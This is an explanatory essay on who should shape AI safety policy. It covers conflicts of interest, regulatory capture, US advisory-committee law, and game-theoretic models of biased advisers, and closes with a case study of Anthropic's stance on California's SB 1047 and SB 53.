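# Who should shape AI safety policy: company leaders, conflicts of interest and the make-up of AI governance boards

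## Background: who advises on AI policy and what a conflict of interest is

AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards and company rules meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The people who write it need to know what the most capable AI systems can do, how they fail and what safeguards would cost. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have much of this knowledge. The people best placed to advise on the rules therefore often work for, or own part of, the companies the rules would bind. This raises the questions of when lawmakers and the public can believe these advisers, and who else should sit on the boards that advise on AI or control the companies.

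*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that governments lack two kinds of knowledge. Agencies struggle to hire and keep machine learning specialists. Even a well-staffed agency also lacks what a firm learns from running its own product: how users behave, how engineers tune a system in use, and how managers weigh one goal against another. Officials who notice the gap ask the companies, which have a stake in the answer. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, opposes most new technology legislation and uses these gaps to argue for restraint, but a government that wanted strict rules would face them too.

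### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

A person has a conflict of interest when a private stake could sway a judgement that others trust them to make on their behalf. Someone with a conflict may still judge honestly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2003), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes actual, potential and apparent conflicts in its guidelines for public officials.

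Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer joins a government board on AI. The executive's shares create a potential conflict of interest as long as the board's work doesn't affect the company. The conflict becomes actual when the board considers a matter that does, such as a testing rule that would delay the company's next model. If the executive has left the firm and sold every share, but the public still believes the executive has a stake, the conflict is only apparent. Once a private interest has distorted a decision, the OECD prefers to call that misconduct or corruption.

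The guidelines count ties to non-profit organisations, trade unions, professional bodies and political groups as private interests, alongside financial ones. A campaigner whose organisation raises funds to fight one harm could therefore have a conflict too, though few people stand to gain or lose as much from an AI rule as the founder of a frontier developer.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest work better for some members of AI boards than for others. Disclosure means declaring the interest, which the OECD says does not resolve a conflict by itself. It adds almost nothing for a famous chief executive, whose employer everyone knows, but is more useful for revealing an academic's consulting fees or an advocacy group's donors.

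Recusal means staying out of the discussion and the vote. The OECD recommends it for conflicts that rarely recur. An AI company executive on a board that discusses only AI would have to recuse themselves from most of the agenda.

A member can divest by selling the interest or placing it in a blind trust, whose manager runs the assets without telling the owner what they are. A blind trust does little good if it holds a founder's shares in one private company, because the founder knows what is in it. Divestment also doesn't remove old loyalties, and a founder has little reason to give up a fortune for a part-time advisory seat.

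Exclusion keeps people with a conflict of interest off the board. In June 2010 President Barack Obama directed US agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees, in a memorandum reprinted in the U.S. Code (2024). The order applied only to registered lobbyists, so an agency could still appoint the chief executive who employed them. A wider ban would have deprived the government of the knowledge it was looking for, and the OECD warns that very strict rules can be unworkable or discourage people from public service.

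The last remedy, counterbalance, keeps the interested member and seats others with different stakes who can contradict that member. It works only if the others know enough to recognise a slanted claim. *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, a 1989 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (a federal body that examines government procedure), ties the proper standard to the committee's role and to the decision-maker's ability to discount or offset a member's bias. An official who understands cars can listen to a tyre maker on tyre safety and allow for its commercial interest. Officials who lack independent knowledge of frontier models cannot do the same with AI companies, which makes leniency towards interested advisers harder to defend in AI than in older industries.

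### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. It differs from a conflict of interest, which belongs to a person. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses a slightly wider definition that includes service to other special interests. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". The usual explanation is that each clause of a law matters much more to a regulated company than to any one voter, so the company is more likely to get involved. Capture does not require bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture in AI need not be corrupt.

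An AI company might want weak rules, which cost it less, or strict rules that cost its rivals more. Dickinson describes how a dominant firm can push for strict rules by promoting its own internal practices as the industry's "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources or a different technical design will struggle to comply.

Dickinson's main example, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, has some of both. A real-estate developer had funded a ballot initiative for stronger privacy rights, and legislators quickly passed their own law to head it off. Dickinson says the legislators relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, who softened the requirements. The law still imposed new compliance work on everyone, and the state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Dickinson does not allege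 bad faith and accepts that the law expanded users' rights.

The privacy law is better evidence that large firms soften regulation than that they plot against small competitors. Almost any rule with fixed costs weighs more on a small firm, whether or not a large one lobbied for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also notes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulation to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers. Still, a company's position is hard to interpret because capture can work in both directions. Critics can attribute its opposition to a bill to cost and its support to a wish to hobble rivals. Interpreting the position requires details of the rule, such as which companies it covers and what new obligations it would place on the supporter.

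Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which argues against a central government regulator, lists schools, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose income AI threatens. Some of them would gain from rules that slow AI down. A board without industry insiders, meaning members who work for or hold a large stake in an affected company, could still include people with an interest in its decisions.

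### Advisory boards and governing boards

An advisory board gives recommendations that nobody has to follow. It can present an argument to a minister or a chief executive, and publishing its advice can make that advice awkward to ignore, but it cannot stop a product launch or change a law. The AI board that the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024 was advisory, as are most ethics councils inside companies.

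A governing board, such as a company's board of directors, has legal power over an organisation, including the power to appoint or dismiss its chief executive. It can force changes that an advisory board could only request, but it has no authority outside the company, including over competitors. Its members also normally owe legal duties to the company, which may conflict with a wider duty to the public.

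The same person can therefore have a lot of influence on one board and very little on another. A representative from a civil-rights organisation who sits on a governing board has a vote over management. On an advisory board, the same representative can only give advice, which the body that appointed them is free to ignore.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most boards that advise the U.S. executive branch and have at least one member who is not a federal employee. Under the Act, these committees only advise, and a federal official makes every decision. A committee lapses after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets another term. When a committee that advises the president publishes a report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what action will follow, or why none will.

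The Act's balance requirement is the closest thing in US law to a rule about who should sit on such a board. Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions. The committee's advice must also be free of inappropriate influence from special interests and the official who appoints the members. The Act does not list the viewpoints a balanced committee needs. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), agencies should consider, "as appropriate", which groups a committee's recommendations might affect, and should recruit broadly. A civil-rights organisation could cite that language when a committee takes up a topic such as AI in hiring, but it could not enforce the regulation in court because the text states that it creates no enforceable right.

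The procedures supporting the requirement have become less extensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains that the older regulation required an agency to file a membership balance plan when it set up a committee at its own discretion. Guidance from 2011 gave the plan nine elements, including the categories from which members would come. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees the committees, then proposed to go further. Its *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2023) sought more diversity, equity and inclusion in how committees work.

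The second Trump administration instead loosened the rules on advisory committees. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) cut parts of the regulation that no statute required. Agencies now submit criteria for choosing members, and the section that once called for a balance plan no longer mentions one. GSA also deleted every reference to diversity, equity and inclusion from the order that governs its own committees. Congress's balance requirement still applies, but agencies have more freedom to decide what it means.

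The Act's other main protection is openness. Agencies must announce meetings, normally at least seven days ahead, let the public attend and submit statements, keep detailed minutes and release the committee's papers. An agency head may close a meeting on specific legal grounds and must give the reasons in writing. Practice has fallen short of this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 11 of the nearly 960 committees then running and found that several did not meet transparency requirements (*Federal Advisory Committees*, 2020). The Society of Environmental Journalists cites a Congressional Research Service count in which 71% of committee meetings in fiscal 2014 were closed. That figure covers committees of every sort, so it is a weak guide to how open an AI board would be.

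Officials can also take advice in ways the Act does not cover. Committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve are exempt, and the director of national intelligence can exempt others on security grounds. The eCFR text also excludes roundtables where people give individual opinions, and meetings where existing groups, such as trade associations, present settled views. An official can therefore hear the individual opinions of several chief executives at one meeting with no duty under the Act to invite anyone who disagrees.

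When the Act applies, a committee member's legal category determines how closely the government examines that member's finances. A "special government employee" works for the government for no more than 130 days in a year and must give independent judgement on its behalf. These members must file financial disclosures and follow conflict-of-interest laws. A "representative" speaks for an outside group, such as an industry, a labour union or the environmental movement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government expects representatives to be partial, and agencies do not review them for conflicts.

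An AI executive who sits as an industry representative gets less scrutiny than a professor who sits as an independent expert, because the executive's bias is known and other members are supposed to offset it. This arrangement depends on the balance requirement. If the other seats go to people with similar interests, the executive's bias is neither closely scrutinized nor offset.

Agencies have also misused the categories. In 2004 GAO found that some had appointed experts as "representatives" of their own fields, so the experts avoided a conflict-of-interest review. The government's ethics office agreed that this was improper. In 2008 GAO told Congress that some agencies might still be doing it.

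Whoever appointed members of either kind can dismiss them at any time, unless a law or presidential directive provides otherwise. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ended several committees by executive order, according to *Federal Advisory Committees*, a letter from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

### Anthropic

Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety more than any other frontier developer does. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company says the technology it builds may be one of the most dangerous in history. It says it builds it anyway because powerful AI is coming regardless, and it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. By late 2026 it was one of the largest AI businesses in the world, selling its Claude models in competition with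 OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic also campaigns for regulation. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and calls for compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control or automated AI research. Such a law would bind Anthropic and every competitor above the threshold, including any with less experience of safety testing. Amodei may well be right about the dangers, and he also has a very large stake in how governments respond to them.

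### Five questions for any board or adviser

Much the same questions arise whether the adviser is a company lobbying for a bill or a member of a presidential council.

1. Who held the seats? This includes who chose the members and which affected groups had nobody there.
2. What power did they have? A balanced board that nobody has to heed may matter less than a lopsided one that can dismiss a chief executive.
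3. What stake did they have? Shares and salaries come first, then funding, careers and public commitments.
4. Could outsiders check what they said? An independent evaluator, an outside body that tests a company's models or audits its safety practices, can sometimes confirm a claim that would otherwise rest on the company's word.
5. Did the body act against its members' interests? A recommendation that costs the people who make it is better evidence of good faith than one that costs only their rivals, though a company may accept a small cost now to avoid a larger one later.

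## When an interested adviser can be believed

Officials can still learn something from an adviser they know has a stake. Economists have worked out how much officials can learn when the adviser gives up nothing to make a claim, and how this changes when the adviser must give something up to make it or must prove it.

### One adviser with a known bias

The standard account is *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). In its model, an adviser knows a fact that matters to a decision, and someone who doesn't know it has to decide. The adviser can say anything without penalty, the decision-maker cannot check it, and both know how far their interests differ.

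In the usual worked example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose it measures how dangerous a new AI model is, and an official must choose how strict a rule to impose, also from 0 to 1. The official wants the strictness to match the danger. The adviser wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, the bias b. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the strictness the official picks and the strictness that person wanted.

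If the official believed every number, the adviser would add b to the truth. The official would expect that and subtract b, the adviser would then add more, and exact figures would no longer be informative. The adviser can still credibly report which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the official then acts on the middle of that range. The maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

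With b = 0.05, that expression comes to 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinct messages:

| Message: the danger lies between | Width of the range | Strictness the official chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The ranges get wider in the direction the adviser wants to push. At the border between two ranges, the adviser has to be indifferent between the two messages, or they would misreport dangers close to it. For example, at the border of 0.47, the adviser wants a strictness of 0.52, which is equally far from the official's responses to the two messages, 0.30 and 0.73. Because the adviser always wants a stricter rule than the truth warrants, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it, here 0.2. Although the adviser is always tempted to exaggerate, the top message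 stays believable, but only because it is so vague, and the official's response to it so strict, that an adviser who knows the danger is moderate would rather not send it.

The pattern is reversed for a company that wants rules looser by the same amount. Its message that the danger is low would cover 0 to 0.53 and its message that the danger is high would cover only 0.87 to 1, so an official would learn more from its warnings than from its reassurances.

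With b = 0.25, the expression for two ranges is exactly 1, not below 1, so only one message is left, and it carries no information. The adviser may be honest and well informed, but the official cannot tell this from what the adviser says.

A small bias does much less damage. With three messages, the official's average squared error falls from 0.083, the figure with no advice, to 0.016. The official would do better still by letting the adviser decide, because the error would then always equal the bias, 0.05, and its square would be only 0.0025. This is a respectable argument for self-regulation, but only when the bias is small. Once the bias b is above about 0.29, the official does better deciding without advice than handing over the decision.

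These figures are for the most informative outcome. The model also allows an outcome in which the official ignores the adviser, who then has no reason to say anything useful. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and gave a correct proof of the theorem.

A bigger problem in applying the model to AI is that the official needs to know the adviser's bias. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example of hidden bias. Seventeen researchers had signed an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. According to *Pitfalls*, five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. A policymaker who took all seventeen for disinterested academics would have had no reason to discount what they wrote.

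### Adding a second adviser

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) asked whether a decision-maker gains by consulting two experts in turn. If both experts lean the same way, the decision-maker does just as well by asking only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. One round of advice still does not reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other may.

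A board with eight AI executives who all want lighter testing rules therefore gains little from adding a ninth, but could gain a lot from giving that seat to someone who wants heavier rules. The result about rebuttal is also a reason to let board members answer each other and record dissents, since a single agreed text hides disagreements an official could learn from.

In the model, both experts know the truth, which is a demanding assumption for an AI board. A civil-rights lawyer may know more than any developer about how a hiring tool treats disabled applicants, but be unable to contradict a developer about whether an AI system helps people make biological weapons. The lawyer can challenge developers' claims about the hiring tool, but to challenge their claims about weapons, the board needs a critic with technical knowledge and access to the AI system, such as an independent evaluator.

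The model also assumes that everyone knows the direction of each expert's bias. A frontier developer's bias is often unclear, because the company might gain from either loose or strict rules. If officials cannot tell which, they do not know whether to give its warnings more or less weight, or whom to appoint to balance its influence.

Two board members can also disagree on one question and agree on another. A company that lets anyone download its models and one that keeps its models private might disagree about licensing, while both want less legal liability. A board with a member from each would look balanced on licensing but lean toward less liability.

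### Costs, admissions and proof

An adviser's claim is more credible when making it falsely would hurt the adviser more than making it truthfully. Suppose a developer says its new model is dangerous and would gain 10 from being believed, perhaps because it wants a strict law. It delays the release to back up the claim. A sincere developer loses 4 from the delay, because it expected trouble from an early release anyway, while an insincere one loses 12. Only the sincere developer would delay, so officials learn something from the delay. If the insincere developer lost only 8, it would delay too, and officials would learn nothing even though the delay hurt both.

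A company's sacrifice is evidence of what it believes only if a company with different beliefs would not have made it. Supporting a law that requires what the company already does is weak evidence, because the company gives up little whatever it believes. Even a sacrifice that is good evidence shows only that the company is sincere, since people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief.

A statement against interest is one the speaker would prefer not to be true, or would prefer others not to believe. The warning from the company that wanted looser rules was an example, and it was precise because the company had no wish to exaggerate in that direction. But the listener has to identify the interest correctly. When the head of an AI company says its products could be catastrophic, the statement may sound like an admission, but it may also advertise how powerful the products are and build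 support for rules that suit the company. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of roughly this in 2025. If a company admitted that its own safeguards had failed a test, that would be harder to explain as marketing.

The strongest support for a claim is proof that others can check. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, contrasts models in which advisers can lie without penalty with work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In that work, advisers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Suppose officials know that every developer has run the same safety test, and that an outsider can confirm any score. The developer with the best score publishes it. Officials then assume that the silent developers did worse, so the one with the next-best score gains by publishing too. This continues until only the developer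 with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing.

The argument fails if officials do not know whether a developer ran the test, because silence could mean the developer has no result to report. It also fails if developers can run many tests and publish only the favorable results. A law that requires specified tests and lets an independent evaluator confirm the results solves both problems.

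Many real claims fall between free talk and proof. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied advisers who can use both free talk and a channel that carries a penalty for misreporting. As that penalty shrinks, the model approaches one with only free talk. A legal duty to report truthfully on safety is a channel with such a penalty, and by the same logic it does little if the penalty is trivial or nobody is likely to detect a false report.

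### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most of the interviewees were in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

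Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and remedies people discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Influence over academic research came up in 10, and the management of information, usually by withholding it, came up in 9. Influence through social or intellectual status and influence through the media each came up in 7.

The counts show which channels worry informed outsiders, not how often a channel changed a policy. The table may have prompted some of the answers. People inside the companies might have described the same meetings differently.

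Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no market to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, but that reason no longer applies. The other said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars, and that reason still applies.

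The interviewees also disagreed about why a company would ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought that some companies could sincerely put public health and safety first. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices, which would spare them new costs and force competitors to catch up. Both explanations can be true of one company, but they predict different behaviour, because a sincere company should sometimes support a requirement it does not yet meet.

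Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Endorsing regulation publicly commits a company to little. The deletions its lobbyists request from legislators are better evidence of what it wants, but outsiders seldom see those requests.

Advice can contain real expertise even when the adviser risks nothing by giving it. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited the company, and the listeners had to separate the two. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Such a debate can improve a rule, but it also excludes groups that have a stake in the outcome but no data.

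Among other remedies, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, and better access to policymakers for civil society. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, these would supply the informed second adviser that policymakers often lack on AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and want policymakers to treat the situation as an emergency. They identified 249 instances of what they classify as mechanisms of capture. The most common types were influence over how people discuss and understand AI, and violations or contentious readings of existing law on matters such as privacy, copyright and labour. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation. These instances show that the tactics are varied and widespread, but they cannot show what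 share of policy decisions the companies won.

Agenda-setting is hard to fit into the model of a single adviser, because that adviser answers a question someone else has chosen, while AI companies help to choose the question. *Brainrot*, by Ilias Chalkidis and Anders Søgaard, gives some idea of what this may leave out. They searched the technical documents of seven leading American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025, along with papers from the main AI conferences. Discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and factual errors got regular attention. Of roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills through overreliance.

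The search relied on keywords, so it could have missed papers that used other terms. Chalkidis and Søgaard also list innocent reasons for the gap. A toxic sentence is easier to detect than a slow decline in someone's ability to write, and companies work first on risks the law already covers. But companies have little commercial reason to study whether people use their products too much. A board whose members all learned what "AI safety" means from this research could miss the subject without anyone trying to hide it.

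### Who gives regulators evidence

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) searched written comments invited by US agencies for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. After removing very short submissions, mass campaigns and unreadable files, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited.

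Businesses cited sources less often than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil-society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so some firms may leave the formal argument to their associations.

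Businesses also did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil-society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

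They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right, but the result is limited because counting citations cannot measure a developer's main advantage, which is what it knows from its own unpublished tests and users. A comment with few sources also requires the regulator to take more on trust. Businesses may know more than anyone else while supplying less evidence that others can check.

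Companies may exert most of their influence outside public comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also point to research on industry's advantages in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony. In those settings, an executive can make a claim without citing a source, and often with no opponent present to dispute it.

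### Whether AI safety invites capture

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety work to head off binding rules. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish between avoiding an existing law, for example by redesigning a product so that the law no longer covers it, and trying to change the law, traditionally by lobbying. They count safety evaluations among the tools for changing the law.

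Their main example is the voluntary "if-then" commitment, in which a developer promises to add certain protections if tests show that its model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. The companies describe their tests as rigorous, which makes the promises look dependable, but they have also described the science of testing as "nascent", which makes legislation look premature. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 submission to the US government. In 2024 Amodei cited the same point in a response to SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

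Outside research can strengthen this position. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. More research makes the tests look more authoritative, and while the research is unfinished, that remains a reason to wait. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to banks paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to give good ratings.

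They do not argue that the safety techniques fail. They also do not prove that the companies adopted the techniques to avoid laws, since their evidence is mainly public documents and how the arguments in them fit together. The two statements about testing are compatible, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's decision this month and still too immature to write into a statute that may last for decades. But it is suspicious if a company relies on its tests whenever it wants to release a model and doubts them whenever someone proposes a law.

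Anthropic fits Yew and Judge's argument less well than it did in 2024, because Amodei has since called for compulsory outside testing. He may have changed his view as the science improved, or the company may now find such a law less burdensome. The argument still applies to any developer that offers voluntary tests as a substitute for rules.

Dickinson argues that lawmaking for fast-moving technology is prone to capture by the best-organised interest groups, in this case the large technology companies. In AI, it is also hard to find a second adviser who could contradict them, because outside knowledge goes out of date, outsiders lack access to the companies' systems, and few other organisations can afford to test them. These problems arise even when the dangers are real. A real danger that only a few companies understand would give them more influence over the response than an invented one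 that any competent critic could expose.

A rule against a real danger can still have a threshold, exemption or deadline that a company chose for its own benefit, so evidence of regulatory capture would not show that AI is safe.

### Capture by other interests

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* accepts that regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee. But Ball thinks that worrying only about AI companies misses much of the risk, because the professions and industries that AI threatens could use a central regulator to restrict it. For instance, they could lobby for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with that profession's work.

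Such a rule might protect patients or legal clients, but it would also protect the incomes of doctors or lawyers. Officials should therefore discount the professions' advice for the same reasons they should discount a developer's. Ball thinks these groups are entitled to argue for their interests, but that elected legislatures should settle the conflicts openly instead of passing them to an agency that looks purely technical.

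Ball's argument is stronger against a regulator with the power to block products than against a mixed advisory board. Advisers with opposing interests can help an official who still makes the decision. But if each adviser can get a restriction written into the rules, the rules may accumulate restrictions that don't serve the public. The argument is also mostly a prediction about how a future regulator would behave, supported by general theory and the record of other industries.

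Ball instead proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits for harm) when users misuse their models. Because the bodies would compete, capturing any one of them would be less valuable than capturing a monopoly regulator. Ball also expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster and find funding more easily than a government agency.

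Competition among certifiers could bring back the problem of the credit-rating agencies. If developers can choose who certifies them, a lenient body may attract the most business, since even a lenient certificate brings liability protection. Ball anticipates a race to the bottom and includes safeguards, among them government power over which bodies may operate. But those safeguards depend on an official who can tell a good certifier from a bad one, and both AI companies and threatened professions would have reason to lobby that official.

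## Anthropic and the state AI safety laws, 2024 to 2026

California passed a law on frontier AI safety in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. Anthropic wrote to the state about what it wanted removed from the vetoed bill, so readers can compare the changes it sought with its public support for regulation.

### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The version before the Assembly in July 2024 required each developer to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test its models and prevent catastrophes. The tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and the state could sue for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

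On July 23 Anthropic (2024) sent its objections to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. It headed the letter "support if amended" but wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form." The company promised its support if legislators made every change it proposed, but said it "may or may not" support the bill if they made only some.

Anthropic's biggest proposed changes concerned enforcement. It wanted developers to decide what their safety plans contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. The proposal would also remove the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed standards, and that an agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong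 ones. The company had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied it to a product launch.

Anthropic also asked legislators to delete a requirement that cloud companies identify large customers, rules on uniform pricing for computing power, and mentions of criminal penalties and perjury. It wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and narrower whistleblower protections that left out contractors.

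One proposal, which Anthropic called the core of its framework, would have increased developers' liability. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had contributed, even if someone misusing the model was also partly to blame. This could have cost Anthropic a great deal, but only after a disaster, and a developer confident in its own safety plan might expect to do better in court than its rivals.

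Nearly everything else on the list would have reduced Anthropic's own duties. Companies facing regulation ordinarily ask for this. It fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic wants heavy rules to crush competitors, since in 2024 Anthropic asked for a heavy bill to be made lighter.

Legislators accepted many of the changes. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but kept mandatory audits, the cloud rule and the short reporting deadline. On August 21, in a letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The company called the burden feasible "for companies like ours" and listed its remaining concerns.

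Accounts differ on whether Anthropic opposed SB 1047. In July 2024 it refused to support the bill as it stood. In August it leaned towards supporting the amended version, but it never asked Newsom to sign it.

In the August letter, Amodei also wrote that more prescriptive rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in two to three years. He called for compulsory outside testing in June 2026, a little under two years later. Critics can still say that such a law would by then cost Anthropic less, but he had at least said in advance that his position might change.

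Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, for reasons that had little in common with Anthropic's. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Anthropic had seen the focus on large developers as a strength of the bill. A law that addressed Newsom's objection would probably have covered more small companies.

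### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier models from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower and included some of the group's recommendations. It became law on September 29, 2025.

California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for their models. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities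 within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts that legislators made to earlier versions of the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The committee does not say who asked for which cut.

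Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the date of the narrower text, and was the only major AI company to do so publicly. It said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Compliance would therefore require little change from Anthropic, so the endorsement is weak evidence of its motives. However, the law would also remove developers' freedom to abandon those practices later. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its support, saying that without the law, competition might push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

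The company also asked for additions to the bill, but not for the audits to be restored. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, which was similar to a power legislators had just removed.

SB 53 matches much of what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Developers decide what their safety plans contain | They do, but the plans must cover ten listed topics |
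| No new agency to set safety standards | No new agency; existing state offices receive the reports |
| 15 days to report an incident | 15 days, with a 24-hour rule for imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Protects employees only |
| No duty on cloud companies to identify customers | No such duty |
| Shared liability when a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | No such liability |

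This does not prove that Anthropic wrote the law. The working group had also recommended transparency, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and a large coalition of civil-society, labour and AI safety organisations supported it. But the law omits the 2024 proposal that could have cost Anthropic the most.

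Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would join the company as its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment is not evidence that he favoured Anthropic while leading the working group, but it shows a limit of disclosure, since people cannot disclose a private interest that arises after their work is finished.

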